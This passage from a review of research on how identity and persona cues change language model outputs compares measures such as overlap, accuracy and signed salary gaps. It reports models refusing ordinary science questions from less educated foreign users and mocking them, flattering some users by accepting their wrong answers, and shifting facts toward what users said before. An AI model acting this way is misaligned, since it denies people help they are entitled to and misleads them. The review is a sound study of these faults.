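Conversation histories written by language models moved answers furthest from the neutral output, followed by names in the user's message. But explicit statements produced the most differences between groups, so a large distance from the neutral output is a poor guide to whether a model treats groups differently.

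Tonneau and colleagues show this more directly, because they correlated the changes from the neutral answer instead of the answers themselves. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the changes for a single group had a correlation of only 0.66 when the types of cue differed. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it indicated. The answers were all "yes", "no" or a number, but if lists behave similarly, overlap with a neutral list would also mostly measure the type of cue.

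The choice of cue also changed the conclusions about bias. In eight of nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users got significantly higher results than white users (such as a higher suggested salary) with one cue and significantly lower results with another.

Some cues barely convey the user's group. GPT-5.2 classified users as Black in 99 percent of cases when the prompt stated that they were Black, but in only 9 to 36 percent when it contained a name common among Black Americans and in under 2 percent when it contained a conversation history. If a study uses names and finds no difference, the result may be weak evidence about what happens when users state their race, though it could still be right for users who reveal only their name.

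### The wording of assigned personas

Wording matters in the same way when researchers assign a persona to the model. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups. They assigned each persona directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through a short interview in which the persona states her race and gender. They also varied whether the prompt conveyed the group through a surname with a title, an ordinary description or labelled categories.

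Prompts that used interviews or names produced the fewest words, such as "heritage" and "resilience", that set a group apart from white or male personas. When Lutz and colleagues assigned a Hispanic persona directly with an ordinary description, 36.5 percent of Gemma 3's self-descriptions were not in English, even though the prompt was in English. With the interview format, all of the self-descriptions were in English.

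Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they convey the group less clearly. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. This can't explain why the interview format reduced stereotypes even with ordinary descriptions, since those state race and gender outright. The interview format also brought survey answers somewhat closer to those of the real groups, so it seems to be a real improvement. A researcher measuring how far a Hispanic persona's text is from the neutral output would get quite different results depending on which of these formats they used.

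### Other points of comparison

Comparing the groups' lists with one another avoids the neutral prompt. Fair-housing investigators in the United States have long made this kind of comparison by sending home-seekers of different races but similar backgrounds to the same estate agent. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, adapted the method by having seven models recommend postcodes in four US cities to Black, Hispanic and white buyers. In every city, at least one model steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered white buyers towards areas with more white residents. Adding the same housing preferences to each buyer's request usually increased the number of models that steered buyers in these ways.

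They also kept a version with no stated race, because comparing only the groups would miss any change that affects everyone who states a race. Comparing groups also can't show which of two different lists is the problem, and the number of comparisons grows quickly, from six pairs for four groups to 28 for eight. Even with a neutral version, the result depends on the cue, so researchers need to test several cues.

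Researchers could score each group without relying on a default user by comparing its list with the lists of all the other groups and averaging the results. But the score would depend on how they define the groups. Suppose that groups A and B get identical lists, and group C's list has an index of 0.20 with both. A and B each average 0.60, and C averages 0.20, so C looks like the outlier. If the researchers split C into two subgroups that get identical lists, all four groups average 0.47 and the outlier disappears, although no list has changed. Weighting groups by population would prevent this, but the largest groups would then dominate the average, much as a default user does.

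The neutral output in most studies may be something that few regular users ever get. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste questions into their own accounts, and sent the same questions to the underlying models without any history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without a history named Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the users' accounts. Some of the difference could come from the chat services' own instructions and settings rather than the users' histories.

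Such studies are expensive and small. Wang and colleagues limited theirs to 13 questions because participants dropped out of longer surveys. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) points out that people from different groups tend to talk to chatbots about different subjects, so a difference between two groups' recommendations may come from the subjects in their chat histories rather than from their identities.

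Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, avoid that problem by comparing recommendations made for the same user. They gave three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, 25 films or songs that a real user had liked, and asked for recommendations with and without a sentence stating the user's gender, age group or both. The recommendations made without that sentence therefore reflected that person's taste instead of a default user's.

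Adding the identity sentence changed the lists only slightly more than rewording the request did. On a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means nothing in common, the average change was 0.45 to 0.61 for rewordings and 0.52 to 0.64 for the identity sentence. Gan and Dong did not include a placebo sentence, so the small difference might come from adding any personal detail. But the identity sentence also moved the lists towards titles more popular in the user's demographic group than among users in general, for all three models and for both films and music, which an irrelevant sentence would be unlikely to do.

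This approach requires detailed records of what people watch or listen to, which few researchers have for chatbot users. It also can't show what happens to new users, who have no history to compare with. A user's 25 favourite films may already reveal much about their age or gender, in which case stating either one would change the output list less than it would for a user with no history.

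## Does overlap show whether the answers are worse?

The overlap between two lists doesn't show whether one is worse. Suppose someone asks for 20 films, then asks again after adding "I am an introvert". The lists have no titles in common, so their Jaccard index is 0, but the user would enjoy 15 films on each, so the second list is as good as the first. Now suppose a parent asks for 20 snacks for a child with a peanut allergy, and adding "I am an extravert" replaces rice cakes with peanut brittle. The lists share 19 snacks, for an index of 19/21 = 0.90, but the second is worse because it includes a snack that could put the child in hospital.

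Researchers have to know what a user likes to judge a list of films. Deldjoo and Di Noia tried to learn this from what users watched later. Responses to questions with one right answer are much easier to judge.

### What a changed answer does to accuracy

For a single answer, the Jaccard index can only be 1 (the same answer) or 0 (a different one). Its average over many questions is therefore just the share of answers that stayed the same. If a persona cue changes ten answers in a multiple-choice test of 100 questions, the average is 0.90 whatever the changes were:

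| The ten changed answers | Average index | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All from right to wrong | 0.90 | −10 points |
| All from wrong to right | 0.90 | +10 points |
| Five in each direction | 0.90 | 0 |
| All from one wrong answer to another | 0.90 | 0 |

Accuracy cannot change by more than the share of answers that changed, so if 99 percent of the answers are the same, accuracy has changed by at most one percentage point. High overlap is therefore good evidence that average accuracy has not dropped much, though a single changed answer may still matter a great deal, as in the snack example. Low overlap does not show whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

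A changed factual answer is more worrying than a changed film list, because two conflicting answers to the same factual question cannot both be right. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models change their factual answers depending on signs of identity in the user's writing.

### Knowledge and grading

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on three tasks, one of which was 1,800 multiple-choice knowledge questions in 18 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The prompts assigned the model a persona, such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant". Within each subject, the researchers compared accuracy between personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Five of the 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, and two remained significant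 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Five significant comparisons are fewer than chance should produce, since about 36 would be significant even with no effect if each had a 5 percent risk of a false positive. The tests were probably too weak to find small differences. Each subject had 100 questions, and McNemar's test counts only those the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other. The exact version of the test needs at least six such questions, all favouring the same persona, so a gap of under six percentage points in a subject could never be significant.

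Across 800 questions in eight high-school subjects, GPT-4o Mini answered 76.6 percent correctly whether it was given a female persona, a male persona or no persona. Its scores in the individual subjects show that on at least 14 of those questions, one persona was right and the other was wrong. An overlap measure would count these as changes, although they cancelled out and neither persona did worse overall.

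In the grading task, the prompt instead described the user, who gave an answer to one of the same questions and asked whether it was correct. Sorokovikova and colleagues found more significant differences between men and women in this task, and in all of them the models accepted a woman's answer more often than a man's. This also happened when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that models may agree more readily with people whom stereotypes usually disfavour, but they did not test this explanation.

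Accuracy alone could miss this leniency. If a model accepts five more of a woman's 100 right answers and five more of her 100 wrong ones, its accuracy stays the same. Comparing how often the model says "yes" to each group reveals the difference, and counting right and wrong answers separately shows whom it harms. A student who is told that a wrong answer is correct gets worse help, even if the reply is friendly.

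### When a description of the user lowers accuracy

The knowledge test assigned the persona to the model, so it doesn't show what happens when the prompt describes the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested user descriptions by placing a short biography before each multiple-choice question and comparing the answers with those given without one. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

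In one experiment, the biographies for each country gave the same hobbies and interests in similar language and differed in education. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| User's biography | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude Opus, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| US, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
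| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude Opus scored 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian than with no biography, but less than one point lower for the more educated Iranian, so the description clearly made its answers worse for a particular kind of user. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3's accuracy in science fell with every biography, and fell more for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so most of its loss probably came from having any biography in the prompt. The same biographies raised its score on TruthfulQA. Either test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether personal details harm Llama 3's answers in general.

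Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Averaged over both question sets, it refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when the prompt had no biography. It declined to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when the prompt contained only the question.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1 percent for highly educated users. One reply correctly identified a bar graph while imitating the user's broken English. On accuracy alone, that reply would at best be scored as correct, so some losses of quality can be found only by reading the text.

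The three models came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not fail in the same way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The results still show that a user description can lower accuracy, and Weeber and colleagues also found losses for some personas when prompts stated the identity explicitly.

Personal information can also improve one kind of answer and make another worse. According to *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), adding a user's history helped models answer questions about that user but led them to give false answers to factual questions, in line with what the user had said before. A single quality score for both kinds of question could hide these false answers.

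### Salary advice

Salary advice has no reference answers to check against, but the answers are amounts, so researchers can measure how far and in which direction they move. For example, two models might each recommend a salary to a man and a woman for each of 100 jobs. The first model suggests $5,000 more for the woman in half the jobs and $5,000 less in the other half. The second suggests $5,000 less for her every time. The man's and woman's amounts never match, so both models have a Jaccard index of 0, and both have an average absolute difference of $5,000. The average signed difference, the woman's salary minus the man's, is $0 for the first model and −$5,000 for the second, which consistently disadvantages women.

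In their third task, Sorokovikova and colleagues had users ask what salary to request as a junior or senior specialist in five fields in Denver. They ran each request 30 times and compared the recommended amounts between personas. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The amounts were often substantially lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates.

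The researchers then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average recommendations. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher amounts than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This pairing is extreme by design, and it also differs in more than identity. "Expatriate" often suggests someone sent abroad by an employer, and "refugee" someone who had to leave a career behind, so a model might infer different work histories. The comparisons between men and women are better evidence of bias, because sex doesn't indicate experience.

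*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) confirms the gap with newer models in a much larger experiment. The experiment collected 86,000 responses about job negotiations, keeping the candidates' qualifications and occupations the same. When the prompts stated the user's gender, recommendations for men were $2,408 higher on average. When only a first name and pronouns indicated gender, all four models tested recommended more to men, from $1,594 more for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 more for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used several names for each gender, so it is less likely that one unusual name caused the result, but all the names were typical of white Americans.

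The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from pay rises to parental leave. Every complete ranking contains the same 25 items, so the Jaccard index between the rankings for men and women is always 1. Yet 24 of the 25 items ranked significantly differently, 10 of them higher for women and 14 higher for men. The odds of a higher rank for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as large for women as for men, while the odds for stock options and other equity were 0.61 times as large.

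The direction of these differences fits a stereotype. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how closely each item was associated with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (absolute correlation 0.71). If the differences were only noise from changing a name, we would not expect them to correlate with the ratings.

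Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination, even if women care more about flexible hours on average and the models have learned real preferences. They add that preferences partly reflect the careers open to people, and cite evidence that the gap between men and women in wanting family-friendly terms shrinks when the long-term cost in pay is made clear.

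The defence is weaker still for the salary figures. A woman might accept less money in return for flexible hours, but the models didn't know whether she wanted that exchange. A lower request could also be sensible if employers punish women for asking for as much as men do, but the experiments didn't observe any real negotiations. They therefore show a consistent bias in the advice but don't measure how much money women lose by taking it.

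### Moral judgments and repeated answers

Moral opinions are harder still to score, since people disagree about the right answer. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured variation instead. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 0 to 5. Fifteen models rated every item ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1.

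Let σ be the standard deviation of the ten ratings that a model gives as one persona to one question. Averaging σ over all personas and questions gives the typical variation between repeats. Costa and colleagues define robustness as its inverse:

*R* = 1 / (average σ)

To measure the effect of personas, they first average the ten ratings for each persona. For each question, τ is the standard deviation of these averages across the 100 personas. Susceptibility is the mean over the 30 questions:

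*S* = average τ

The last column below divides the variation between personas by the variation between repeats, which is the same as multiplying *S* by *R*:

| Model | Robustness *R* | Variation between repeats, 1/*R* | Susceptibility *S* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.751 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.809 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.821 | 12 |
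| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.043 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.667 | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.915 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.698 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 changed their ratings by similar amounts from persona to persona. But Claude's answers hardly vary on repetition, so a single pair of its answers from two personas is much easier to interpret than a pair from DeepSeek. Across all 15 models, robustness (how steady a model's answers are) and susceptibility (how strongly a persona affects them) were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

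The robustness scores make the models look more different than they are. Because *R* is inversely related to variation, small variations produce very large scores. A score 33 times higher corresponds to a variation of 0.009 instead of 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 5. *R* also falls quickly as temperature rises, so the scores describe the models at a temperature of 0.1, not at the settings a chat service might use.

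Costa and colleagues infer that a model's initial training on text determines its susceptibility. They infer that later training determines its robustness, because models from the same company have similar scores. These are reasonable guesses at best, because the study covered only 15 models from six families and did not experiment on training itself. The prompts also told the models to play a character, so high susceptibility may mean that a model is good at following that instruction.

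Neither number shows which way the answers moved. Without a persona, the models' average rating for purity was 1.95. One persona raised it to 4.40 and another lowered it to 1.02. The distance from the neutral answer would show that both personas changed the rating, but you need the ratings themselves to tell whether a persona makes a model more traditional.

Repeating the same question may also miss variation caused by question order. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models personality questionnaires in 250 different question orders at temperature zero. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation and could influence later answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, individual answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger models varied less than small ones,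 but anyone comparing two personas' scores from one question order could still mistake this variation for a difference in personality.

### Which persona does best depends on the prompt

Besides question order, researchers make other choices that they may not expect to matter. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested how much such choices change the results of assigning personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They used all 48 combinations of four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. With each combination, five models from the Llama and Qwen families answered under 41 conditions, one of which had no persona.

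They measured three kinds of instability:

- **Accuracy:** the average gap in a persona's accuracy between two settings.
- **Outcome:** how much the personas' ranking by accuracy varies between settings, with more weight on settings where the personas' scores are far apart.
- **Question correctness:** 1 minus a Jaccard index, calculated as the number of questions a persona answers correctly in every setting divided by the number it answers correctly in at least one.

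The index in the last measure makes a useful comparison with accuracy:

| Model | Average accuracy, percent | Average gap between settings, points | Jaccard index of correctly answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 0.47 |

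Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy differed by only one point, on average, between any two settings. But of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 42 percent correctly in all 48. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant even when overlap is low.

The index is so low partly because one mistake in 48 settings removes a question from the numerator. A model with an independent 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would be right in all 48 only 38 percent of the time. For the smallest models, lucky guesses also add many questions to the denominator. The near-zero value for Llama 3.2 1B therefore does not mean that two of its runs had almost no correct answers in common.

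Guerra-Solano and Li varied one choice at a time to find out which mattered most. Changing the wording of the task generally caused the most instability, and changing the temperature the least. The comparison for question correctness slightly favours temperature, because a question had fewer chances to drop out across three temperatures than across four task wordings. The average gap in accuracy does not grow with the number of options tested, and it was also considerably larger for task wording.

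However, the four wordings also differed in what they asked for. Two asked only for the number of the answer, and the other two asked the model to explain its reasoning first. The versions with explanations were less stable. Adding "explain your answer" changes how the model works through the question, and setting the temperature to zero will not remove that effect.

Each model's best and worst personas also changed with the setting. Guerra-Solano and Li compared a stable setting, which used temperature 0 and asked only for the answer, with an unstable one, which used temperature 1 and asked for an explanation in keeping with the persona. There were 41 conditions, and several were probably almost equally accurate, so chance could easily change which came first. Results from one setting are therefore not enough to conclude, for example, that an engineer is the best persona for mathematics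 or that a model is biased against a particular group.

Stability does not guarantee quality either. Four of the five models were more accurate at the more stable settings, but Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 72.8 percent accuracy there and 74.5 percent at the less stable ones. As printed, the two groups of settings differ only in temperature, although the surrounding text suggests the prompts were meant to differ too.

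### Matching the measure to the claim

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of how chatbots treat users with different names, distinguishes differences in quality and harmful stereotypes from general differences between responses. OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in the system card, or safety documentation, for GPT-5.6. The distinction is just as useful for persona cues, because each kind of claim needs its own evidence:

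| Claim about a persona cue | Suitable measure | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the output | Overlap, or the share of answers that changed | Repeats and a placebo cue |
| It makes the output worse | Accuracy for factual questions, fit with the user's preferences for recommendations | Correct answers, or evidence of what the user likes |
| It biases the output | Average change with its direction, compared between groups | Matched prompts and several cues for each group |
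| It makes the output less stable | Variation between repeats, with and without the cue | Several runs, question orders and task wordings |

Researchers can often calculate several of these measures from one set of outputs, without running the model again. In the salary experiments, the same responses show how often the amounts changed, how much they varied between repeats and which group got less. Measuring quality usually takes more work, because someone has to supply correct answers, track what users choose or read the replies.

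*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) defines consistency as coherent responses from the same assigned persona across different tasks and runs. It found that consistency varied by task and was higher in more structured tasks. A persona that answers questionnaires consistently may therefore be less consistent in an essay. Consistency within one persona also wouldn't show that different personas get equal treatment.

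All these comparisons are simplest for the first reply. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* points out that researchers cannot replay a whole chat with another name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. In a long conversation, the final answers may differ because the users asked different questions along the way, even if the model would have answered any given question equally well under either name.
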